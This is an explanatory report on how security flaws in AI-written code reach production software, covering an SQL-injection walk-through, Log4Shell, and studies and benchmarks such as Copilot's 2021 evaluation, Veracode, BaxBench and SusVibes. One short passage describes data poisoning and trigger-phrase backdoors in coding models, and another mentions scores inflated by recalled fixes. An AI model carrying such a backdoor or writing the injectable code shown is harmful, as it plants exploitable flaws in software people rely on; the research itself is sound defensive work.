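# AI-generated code as a route for model errors into critical software

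## How a coding model's mistake reaches software that runs no AI

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests, writes or edits program code. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing. The most capable are agents, which take a task described in ordinary language, change files across a whole project and return the result for approval. Both produce text in a programming language, which runs like any other code once it is part of a program. A payroll system that contains AI-written code doesn't need AI to operate, but any mistake the model made in that code remains in the system for as long as the code is in use.

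*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center, was an early attempt to map the problem. It sorts the risks into three categories: models write insecure code, attackers can tamper with the models themselves, and there are downstream effects, such as insecure output ending up in the data that trains later models. Ji and colleagues also gave five models from early 2024 67 requests for C code, and almost half of the resulting snippets contained bugs. Other researchers had designed those requests to provoke bugs, so the result doesn't show how often everyday AI-written code is faulty. Ji and colleagues also thought that most AI-written code in professional settings probably passes through testing and security checks before anyone uses it, so a lot depends on how good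 those checks are at catching a particular error.

### One faulty line, from request to release

Suppose that a programmer at an online shop asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up orders by the customer's surname. (The shop is invented; the error is one of the best known in computing.) The shop keeps its orders in a database, and programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. The assistant returns this line:

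```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

The line pastes whatever the customer typed into the middle of a command. For Smith it works. For O'Reilly the apostrophe closes the quotation too early, and the database receives a garbled command. And a visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the surname box turns the command into this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
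```

Because 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every customer's orders. This error is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry for it, describes variants in which the attacker deletes the stored records or runs commands on the machine itself. The long-established fix is a parameterized query, which is easy to apply. It sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so nothing a visitor types can act as part of the command.

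Security specialists distinguish a type of error from its occurrence in a product. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the public list of weakness types, and SQL injection is number 89. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* defines the term as a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. Once a specific vulnerability in a specific product becomes public, it gets its own number on a different list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains the difference between the two lists. The shop's line is a case of CWE-89 as soon as the assistant writes it, and it becomes a vulnerability when the shop puts the function on a page that strangers can reach. It will probably never get a CVE number, because the shop's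 system is not a product that anyone else uses, so a count of model errors based on CVEs will miss it.

Ji and colleagues partly attribute insecure code like this to the training material. Models learn from public code repositories, which contain known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure practice. Developers have also tended to grade models on whether the code works, with tests such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. A query with the customer's name pasted in passes any test that uses an ordinary name such as Smith.

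The programmer tries the function, sees that it returns the right orders, and accepts it. Some programmers may trust the tool too much. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% of whom thought AI code was more secure than human code. But a programmer could accept this line without any special trust in AI, because the function does what they asked for and the flaw has no visible symptom.

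Next the programmer saves the work as a commit, a recorded change to the project's code with its author and date. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version, and a colleague may review it. People were unreliable at such review before coding assistants were common. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 participants, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' vacations. Each participant got, at random, either a version with a pasted SQL query much like the shop's or one that failed to reject a negative number. The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After the first pass, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability and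 let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still could not find it.

The SQL flaw was much easier to spot than the other one because the attack is well known, so reviewers are more likely to catch the shop's line than that total suggests. However, the participants were asked to review a single change, and in real projects many pull requests from agents get no human review, according to the repository studies that *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes. Those studies also found that when people do review AI-generated code, they go through more rounds than they do with human code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that even agents' security patches repeat a narrow set of weaknesses, including injection flaws. Reviewers often missed these and merged the patches, while rejecting other changes over minor issues.

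Automated checks do better against this error. Static analysis inspects code for known error patterns without running it, and MITRE rates it highly effective against SQL injection. Such a tool can trace data from the surname box to the database command and raise a warning. It can miss the error when the command passes through a custom function or an outside library whose code it cannot read, and it also raises false alarms, which programmers learn to ignore. Tests that feed varied input to the running program can also find the error, and MITRE rates them moderately effective. A team that runs these tools and acts on the warnings will probably catch the line shown above. The error is more likely to go undetected in projects that skip the tools, or when it sits one layer deeper in the code.

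If nobody catches the faulty line, it ships with the next release as a latent defect, an error that causes no failure until particular conditions occur. If the line puts user input directly into a database query, an attacker can trigger the failure, and so can a user whose name contains an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly. Other latent defects cause failures only under unusual load. A function that reads every matching order into memory runs well against a test database of 200 rows but may crash the server on the busiest shopping day of the year.

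### Dependencies and the arithmetic of exposure

The damage can spread beyond the one shop if the programmer publishes the lookup function as a library, a package of reusable code. Other programmers build the library into their own software, and it becomes a dependency, meaning code that another program needs in order to work. Those programs may be dependencies of others, so a company four steps away can run the faulty line without having heard of the library. MITRE lists real cases of SQL injection flaws in a library for database authentication, and in a firewall and a file-transfer system that attackers exploited.

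The number of systems a flaw reaches depends on where the flaw is. In a hypothetical case, 10 flaws in libraries that each run on 100,000 systems would reach far more systems than 1,000 flaws in applications that each run on 10.

| Where the flaws are (invented figures) | Flaws | Systems per flaw | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Libraries | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

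The libraries hold about 1% of the flaws but account for about 99% of the exposures. Fixing half of the application flaws prevents 5,000 exposures, while fixing a single library flaw prevents 100,000. The number of systems or users that a faulty change affects is called its blast radius. It is largest in infrastructure software, meaning the operating systems, widely used libraries, cloud control systems and industrial controllers that many other systems depend on. A coding model's error rate is therefore of little use for judging danger without also measuring where the code goes. The multiplication overstates exposure in one respect, because a system may contain a flawed library but never call the faulty function or never pass a stranger's input to it.

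The standard real example, Log4Shell, predates AI coding. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. In July 2013 a member of the open-source community requested a feature that would let Log4j look up data held elsewhere, and supplied the code. The project's volunteers reviewed the code and committed it on July 18. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's inquiry, anyone who could get text into a log message could then make the program fetch and run code from a server they controlled. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021, more than eight years after the commit. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the feature's security implications could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources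 for one. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it.

By then the flaw was in software whose owners had never chosen Log4j. Google (2021) counted over 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, or roughly 4% of the total. Most depended on Log4j indirectly. In Google's first count, which included a related component later found to be unaffected, the flaw was more than one level down the chain of dependencies for over 80% of the packages, and five levels down for a majority. Depth slows the repair because many packages must wait for the package beneath them to release a fix. Java projects also commonly name one exact version of each dependency, so a fix moves up a level only when a maintainer updates the version number. There was no list of who used Log4j. One federal department reported 33,000 hours of work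 to protect its own networks.

In 2025, almost four years after the fix, about 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads still contained the flaw, according to *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* by Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central. However, as of July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure and had found less exploitation than many experts predicted, though no authoritative source was tracking it.

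### Mistakes, shared flaws and planted flaws

The shop's query is an ordinary mistake in one program, the kind human programmers also make. Whoever finds it can correct it there or in the library that spreads it.

A flaw is harder to clear up when it appears in many separate programs whose programmers used the same model or similar ones. If an assistant gives the pasted query to 5,000 programmers, there are 5,000 copies with no dependency linking them and no central package to patch. Attackers gain from such repetition. MITRE describes an episode in 2008 in which a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers because it worked against many different programs. Those programs predate coding assistants, so people can repeat one another's errors without AI, but a few popular models could make the repetition more exact. Ji and colleagues describe an error specific to models,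 which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Some of the invented names recur across models, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for programmers to install it.

Because models learn from public repositories, an attacker can plant flaws by seeding those repositories with bad code to make a model more likely to reproduce it. Researchers call this data poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a request contains a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker, and Ji and colleagues warn that the trigger may survive the developers' attempts to remove it. A reviewer looking at the finished code may be unable to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake.

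### Why the code outlives the model

Replacing a coding model does not fix the code it has already written. A company whose chatbot gives wrong answers about medicine doses can replace the model, and the next answer comes from the new one. An online shop's order page, however, may run a faulty line that a coding assistant wrote once, without using the assistant again. If the model's developer withdrew it, the line would still be in the shop's repository, in any published library that includes it and in every program that depends on that library. Someone would have to find the line, rewrite it and get the new version to everyone who runs the old one.

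Much AI-written code stays unchanged for at least its first months. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects, each for at least five months after the merge. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines from assistants that work under a developer's supervision (mainly GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex), 34.5% of human lines, and 38.0% of the lines from Devin, an agent marketed as an autonomous software engineer. These rates don't measure how many lines were flawed. A line may survive because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since, and only about 36% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes.

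The evidence on how long agents' code lasts compared with human code is weaker than the evidence that it survives. In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis. Supervised assistants' code lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain, but Devin's code showed no difference in any version that compared code within the same projects. By every count the researchers used, humans made most of the later changes to agents' code, so people would have to do most of the work of correcting a withdrawn model's errors.

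Those people would first have to know which lines to look at. The two survival studies identified an agent's work by signs such as the name of a branch or the account that opened the pull request. When Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests that carried such signs, the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them. In 21.8% a human had made some too, in 6.2% a human had made them all, and the rest were unclear. Other AI-generated code is harder to trace, because a suggestion that a programmer accepts in an editor and commits under their own name may leave no sign of the model's involvement. Much like the Log4j volunteers in 2021, a developer that discovered a recurring error in its model could announce a fix but would have no list of the places that need it.

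Meanwhile, if the shop's library is public, the faulty line may be included in the training data for later models. A model trained on the pasted query could suggest it to another programmer long after the model that first wrote it is no longer in use. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how much current AI-written code would affect future models.

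## The 2021 GitHub Copilot experiment and later tests of code models

In August 2021, two months after GitHub released Copilot, researchers at New York University and the University of Calgary made the first systematic attempt to measure how often coding assistants write vulnerable code. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, had Copilot complete 1,689 programs and judged about 40% of them vulnerable. Researchers still cite that figure in 2026, but it describes an early preview of one product, on tasks the team chose because they make errors likely.

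### 89 unfinished programs

In 2021, Copilot was a completion tool, not an agent. It ran on a descendant of OpenAI's Codex, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained further on public code from GitHub. Programmers could also open a window with a longer list of alternative completions, ranked by a confidence score.

The researchers started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types. They dropped seven, mostly because those weaknesses can't be identified from a single file of code. For each of the other 18, they prepared three short, unfinished programs in C or Python. They took some from MITRE's examples and some from the documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and wrote the rest themselves. None of the 54 programs contained the weakness at the start, but an obvious way of finishing each one would introduce it. The researchers added 17 variations on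 one database task and 18 chip design tasks in Verilog, a hardware description language, for a total of 89 scenarios.

The researchers asked Copilot for 25 completions of each scenario and threw out duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the C and Python programs with CodeQL and the rest by hand. They looked in each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, and did not check whether the program worked. If a completion broke off halfway or called a function that did not exist, they gave it the benefit of the doubt.

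One of the C scenarios shows what a verdict of "vulnerable" meant in practice. The unfinished program generates three random numbers and ends with a comment asking for their conversion to text. For the first number, Copilot's top suggestion comes down to this:

```
float a = (float)rand();   // already there
char s1[32];               // Copilot
sprintf(s1, "%f", a);      // Copilot
```

The second line reserves room for 32 characters, and the third writes the number there as text without checking that it fits. A number of this type can take up to 47 characters in this format, plus one to mark the end, and any excess overwrites the neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overwrite to run their own code. Nine of the 19 usable completions had this weakness, out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), which MITRE ranked first on its 2021 list.

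However, this program can't overflow. Its numbers come from `rand()`, which on the researchers' system returns at most 2,147,483,647, and that takes only 17 characters to print. The lines become dangerous if somebody reuses them for larger numbers. Pearce and colleagues aimed to count weaknesses whether or not anyone could exploit them, and they acknowledged that CodeQL is poor at working out buffer sizes and may have flagged some safe programs. So part of the 40% is harmless as it stands. Many of the programs also had other weaknesses that the researchers deliberately left out of the count.

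### Results by weakness, wording and language

Across the 54 scenarios in C and Python, 44% of the programs Copilot generated were vulnerable. Its top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the scenarios, which matters because a novice is likely to accept the top suggestion.

The rate depended heavily on the type of weakness. Only 19% of Copilot's programs in the cross-site scripting scenarios had that flaw, in which a website repeats a visitor's text without neutralizing it, so an attacker can plant code that runs in someone else's browser. When a program had to pass a user's input to the operating system, 55 of 66 programs let the user add commands of their own. In another three scenarios, the program had to request memory, which the computer may refuse. Of those 66 programs, 58 could crash because they used the memory without checking that they had received any.

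To test the effect of wording, the researchers took one task, a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database, and changed one detail at a time. They were testing for SQL injection weaknesses.

| Version of the request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 25 |
| Comment reworded, same meaning | 10 of 25 |
| Comment begins "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
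| Spelling mistakes throughout | 13 of 23 |
| A safe database function added nearby | 0 of 18 |
| An unsafe database function added nearby | 17 of 18 |

With so few completions per version, most of these differences could be chance, but the difference between the last two rows is too large for that. Copilot continued in the style of the code around it. An assistant that behaves this way will probably write safe queries in a project that already handles its database carefully and repeat the flaw in a project that already has it.

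Half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% in Python and 28% in Verilog. These rates can't be compared directly because the C scenarios mostly involved memory errors that ordinary Python code can't contain, and the Verilog scenarios used a separate list of hardware weaknesses. Copilot also struggled to write Verilog, producing only 198 usable programs for the 18 scenarios.

Like the requests that Ji and colleagues used, these scenarios were designed to provoke errors, so the 40% rate does not apply to everyday AI-written code. Copilot also changed quickly. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 replication found vulnerabilities in around 27% of Copilot's code.

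### Veracode's repeated test

Since 2025, Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has given successive models the same test of 80 tasks. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, outdated encryption methods and log injection, in which a visitor's text forges entries in the program's records. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. Each function can be completed securely or insecurely, and the request contains no guidance on security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code.

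The average pass rate in Veracode's security tests of AI-generated code has hardly changed. In *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), published in July 2025, more than 100 models produced code with a security flaw in 45% of tasks, a pass rate of 55%. The rate was again 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in the July announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The 56% figure pools four rounds of testing, so a few new models could not change it much, but most of the new models were no better than the old ones. Of the 11 in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), six passed between 50% and 53% of the time, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62%, according to Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026). On an 80-task test, the gap between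 those two models is about five tasks.

The results for the separate weaknesses are more informative than the average:

| Weakness | Pass rate, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outdated encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

Veracode's overall pass rate of 56% depends heavily on which four weaknesses the company chose to test. The rate would have been about 85% with only encryption and SQL injection, and below 15% with only cross-site scripting and log injection.

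The two low scores are also where I would expect a scanner's verdict to be least certain.

Text in a log or on a web page is dangerous only if it comes from an untrusted source and no other part of the program sanitizes it. A single function often doesn't show whether either is true, so a scanner that treats the text as unsafe by default will fail functions that would be harmless in a program that sanitizes the text elsewhere. Veracode also has a commercial interest in bad results, and its spring update recommends mandatory scanning. Still, a model that omits sanitization by default will produce a real flaw whenever the rest of the program omits it too.

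Veracode contrasts its security figures with a syntax pass rate near 100%, and describes the difference as a gap between code that works and code that is secure. But correct syntax only means that the code compiles, so measuring that gap requires running the programs to see whether they work.

### Benchmarks that run the code and attack it

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests from strangers. The models had to build 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The researchers ran every program, tested whether it did its job, and then attacked it with exploits that security experts had written. They chose this method over scanners, which raise false alarms and miss entire classes of flaws. A successful attack proves that a program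 is insecure, but a program that withstands every attack may still have a hole that nobody tried, so the scores can overstate security but not understate it.

Of the models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%, while the company's o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and withstood the attacks, at 35%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

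Building a new backend is still easier than most professional work, in which programmers add to large systems that other people wrote. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SusVibes to test agents on this kind of work. (Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.) The benchmark has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects and covers 79 types of security weakness. To make each task, the researchers took a past commit that fixed a known vulnerability, went back to the version just before it and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. The agent is asked to write the missing feature but isn't told about the flaw. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175. The project's existing tests check whether the new feature works, and the tests from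 the security fix check whether it has the old flaw.

The best-performing combination was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet working through a tool called SWE-agent. Of its solutions, 57% worked but only 11.8% were also secure, so about four in five of the working solutions were vulnerable.

In one task, an agent had to write a function for Django, a widely used framework for building websites, that checks a password against the stored record. Some accounts have no usable password, and for those the secure version runs a dummy check that takes as long as a real one. The agent's version returned an answer immediately. The answer was correct, so the code passed the functional tests, but an attacker can time the responses to work out which usernames exist.

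Endor Labs, another company that sells security tools, runs SusVibes tasks on new models. It tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them there was ever a vulnerability. The table shows the 2025 result alongside Endor Labs' September 2026 scores, which come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The task sets and scoring rules differ somewhat, so the first row is only a rough baseline.

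| Model and tool | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Fable 5.0, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

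The top secure score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has risen quickly from 24% in April 2026, whereas Veracode's average is flat. This may be because Endor Labs' agents can read the whole project and are reminded about security, while Veracode's models complete one function without a reminder. But some of the recent progress comes from producing code that works more often. Between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of solutions that worked rose by more than 13 percentage points, while the share of working solutions that were secure fell slightly.

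The agents can find subtle problems. In Home Assistant, a home automation system, the original programmers had published the error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 was the only model to avoid this flaw. It read the code that serves files, found that the route bypassed the login, and put the log on a page that requires a login (Compagna 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

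Because the fixes are public, a model may also have seen the answer in training. Compagna (2026) found in June that some earlier scores had been inflated by recalled fixes and by copies of the fix left in the agent's workspace. Endor Labs now discards solutions it identifies as copied or recalled. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, while GPT-6 Astra had no solutions to discard. The tool a model runs in also affects its score. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.0 was mid-table in Claude Code but reached 29% in the Cursor editor, the best result on the leaderboard at the time.

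The objection about tempting scenarios also applies to SusVibes. Every task is one where human programmers first wrote a vulnerable version, so the failure rate on ordinary features should be lower, and the scores don't show that agents do worse than people. A failed task also isn't equivalent to a vulnerability in a released product, because the patch hasn't been through review or scanning. The benchmark does show that passing a project's functional tests is weak evidence that a patch is secure. Of Fable 5.1's 156 patches that passed them, 89 were insecure. Producing the patches cost $672, and Haynes estimates that reading all 156 would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour.

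### Why working code is often insecure

The shop's pasted query would pass functional tests that use ordinary names, and functional tests miss subtler flaws too. A vulnerability in the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs, came from doing two steps in the wrong order. When a program copied items from a list into the same list, the compiler stored the list's new length before it copied the items, so later checks used the wrong length and let the program write outside the list. Every functional test in the project still passes with this flaw present. Veracode argues that AI developers train models to write code that passes such tests and satisfies users. If so, the training does little to favour the secure order.

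The training material is another cause, as Ji and colleagues also argued. Pearce and colleagues pointed out that a model like Copilot's produces the most likely continuation of a program, which is not necessarily the best one. When they asked for code to store passwords, it often chose MD5, which programmers once considered secure. MD5 was long obsolete by 2021, but old projects still contain it. In Veracode's spring 2026 results, models passed only 29% of the time on Java. Veracode suspects a similar cause, since public repositories hold a lot of Java code that predates modern security practice.

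Old code can't be the whole explanation. Public repositories are also full of SQL queries built by pasting in user input, yet models now avoid SQL injection in most of Veracode's tasks. A parameterized query fits on one line, but preventing cross-site scripting may require following a piece of text through several functions or files, which Veracode thinks models do badly.

People also rarely ask for secure code. Someone who asks for a page that looks up orders doesn't add that strangers must not be able to read the whole database. If this omission were the main problem, adding a sentence about security to the request would largely solve it.

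### Instructions, fine-tuning and reasoning

Telling models to write secure code has helped only a little in the tests so far. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 50 security-sensitive tasks with and without an explicit instruction to do so. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8% with the instruction, though one model did slightly worse.

Both authors founded the company that makes the analyser they used, and its results need careful interpretation. A typical finding concerns a C program that requests memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the total is 4,294,967,300 bytes, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the result wraps around to 4 and the program receives four bytes for more than a billion numbers. The analyser finds such values mathematically and counts the flaw as proven. But on a 64-bit computer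 this multiplication normally doesn't wrap, and the rest of the program may never allow such a large `n`. The authors report that six common scanners missed 88 of 90 proven flaws. Some of those misses may be lines that didn't need to be flagged, although the authors made six of seven selected examples fail in purpose-built test programs.

More specific advice did slightly better in SusVibes. With a general reminder about security, Claude 4 Sonnet had a secure score of 11.8% and produced working solutions for 57% of tasks. When Zhao and colleagues named the exact weakness to avoid, the secure score rose to 15.1% and the share of working solutions fell to 55.4%. They also had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it started, which raised the secure score to 14.5% but cut working solutions to 50%, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.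 It picked about seven weaknesses per task, when usually only one applied, and still often missed the right one.

Asking a model to check finished code looks more promising. Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flawed programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. So the models had often learned the relevant information but did not apply it when writing the code. The experiment included no secure programs, so it is unclear how often the models would flag secure code as vulnerable.

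Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared it with three prompting methods on ten scenarios in four languages. Fine-tuning worked best, and they reported that it reduced weaknesses by about 80% on average. But the training examples were secure completions of the same ten scenarios used in the test, so the result may not carry over to new tasks. Every method could eliminate SQL injection, but faulty checking of user input was much harder to remove. Some repairs introduced new input-checking weaknesses, often in the code that the model had added to clean the input.

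Models that reason step by step before answering do somewhat better. Underhill reports that in Veracode's 2026 results they passed 56% of the time, against 51% for other models. Model size and specialization in coding made almost no difference. In the spring update, OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70% to 72% of the time, and Veracode suggests that the reasoning acts as an internal code review. Greater general ability improves security less reliably. In SusVibes, Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced working code far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all four tested models could solve, its solutions were secure 21.4% of the time, against 30.4% for the older model.

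## Trials with programmers and comparisons with human-written code

Tests of a model on its own can't settle whether coding assistants make software less secure, because programmers may reject or repair vulnerable suggestions, and programmers without an assistant write vulnerable code too. Researchers have to compare people who use an assistant with similar people who don't. The two best-known trials of this kind, both from 2022, seem to disagree. In one, the assisted participants wrote less secure code, and in the other the assistant made little difference.

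### Two early trials

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, Stanford University, 2022) describes a trial in which 47 participants, about 85% of them students, had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. Participants with the assistant could copy code from its separate panel into their answers. Two raters then graded the security of each answer.

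| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, participants had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside `/safedir`. The assistant's code typically checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../private.txt` passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the function opens a file outside the folder. Working out the file's real location before checking it prevents this. Participants who did this either knew the technique already or found it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less. In the signing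 task, the assistant often used libraries whose documentation contains a warning that they are insecure. A programmer would see that warning when reading the documentation to learn how to use the library, but probably not when pasting in a finished function.

On every task, assisted participants rated the security of their own answers higher on average than the control group rated theirs, despite usually doing worse. On the folder task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

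The evidence of harm is weaker than the table suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so each accounts for about seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security classes, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The paper also gives two figures for the share of the control group whose database code was open to SQL injection, 7% in the text and 21% in the results table. If 21% is correct, the difference from the assisted group's 36% could easily be due to chance.

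In the other trial, at New York University, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022, *Lost at C*) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for managing a shopping list. Half the students had a completion tool modelled on Copilot. Three of the researchers then read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and recorded the flaws. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's top-25 list.

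Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was more than 10% above the control group's. They borrowed this kind of test from medicine, where researchers use it to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable margin. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), even though the assisted group's average was 22% lower. They concluded that assistants introduce no new security risks, which is too broad because the test could only exclude an increase of more than 10%, in one C program written by students.

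The two trials conflict less than they appear to. Perry and colleagues also set a C task and found no clear difference on it either. Their assisted group did worse on tasks that required specific knowledge, such as which library is safe, that the other participants had or looked up. In the shopping-list program, the most common mistake was using a pointer, the address of something in memory, without checking that it pointed to anything. People forget that check with or without help, and both groups averaged about two severe flaws per function, so there was little good practice for the assistant to displace.

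Working conditions may matter as well. The Stanford participants were short of time and could paste in a whole answer. The New York students had two weeks and a set of tests to run, and the model added a few lines at a time to code they had mostly written themselves. Model quality can't explain the milder result in New York, because Sandoval and colleagues used the weaker model. Neither team varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which made the difference.

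### Trials with professional developers

Two trials from 2026 used newer assistants and mostly or entirely professional programmers. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork. They assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 to use the paid version. Everyone built the same small web application in Python, with user accounts and a list of links for each user, and the instructions told them to pay attention to security. The researchers checked the 138 working applications for five weaknesses. These are the shares of applications that had four of them:

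| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The average security score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. After adjustment for experience and other factors, the advantage of paid Gemini fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Programming experience had a clearer effect. Roughly five more years raised the odds of avoiding a given weakness by about 23%.

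If anything, Gemini helped a little, mainly where a well-known function solves the problem, as with password storage. But the participants worked unsupervised, and Jost and colleagues relied on them to report which tools they used. The researchers excluded seven people in the control group who admitted to using AI. If others used it without saying so, the groups were more alike than intended, and the trial would understate any effect of the assistant, good or bad.

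Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 freelance developers and recorded their screens as each did one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone completed it, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox, then count the unread messages. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it.

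No program in either group was fully secure. For example, none of the connection code checked that the certificate presented as proof of a server's identity belonged to the server the program was trying to reach. An attacker who intercepts the connection could present a certificate for a different server and read the traffic. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two of the 44 deliberately raised it with Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert and still got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the code when the developer asked for a second check.

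Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of the missing server checks. It fixed none of the main flaws in the Gmail programs. We can't tell from the trial whether Copilot makes a fully secure program less likely, because none of the developers working without it wrote one.

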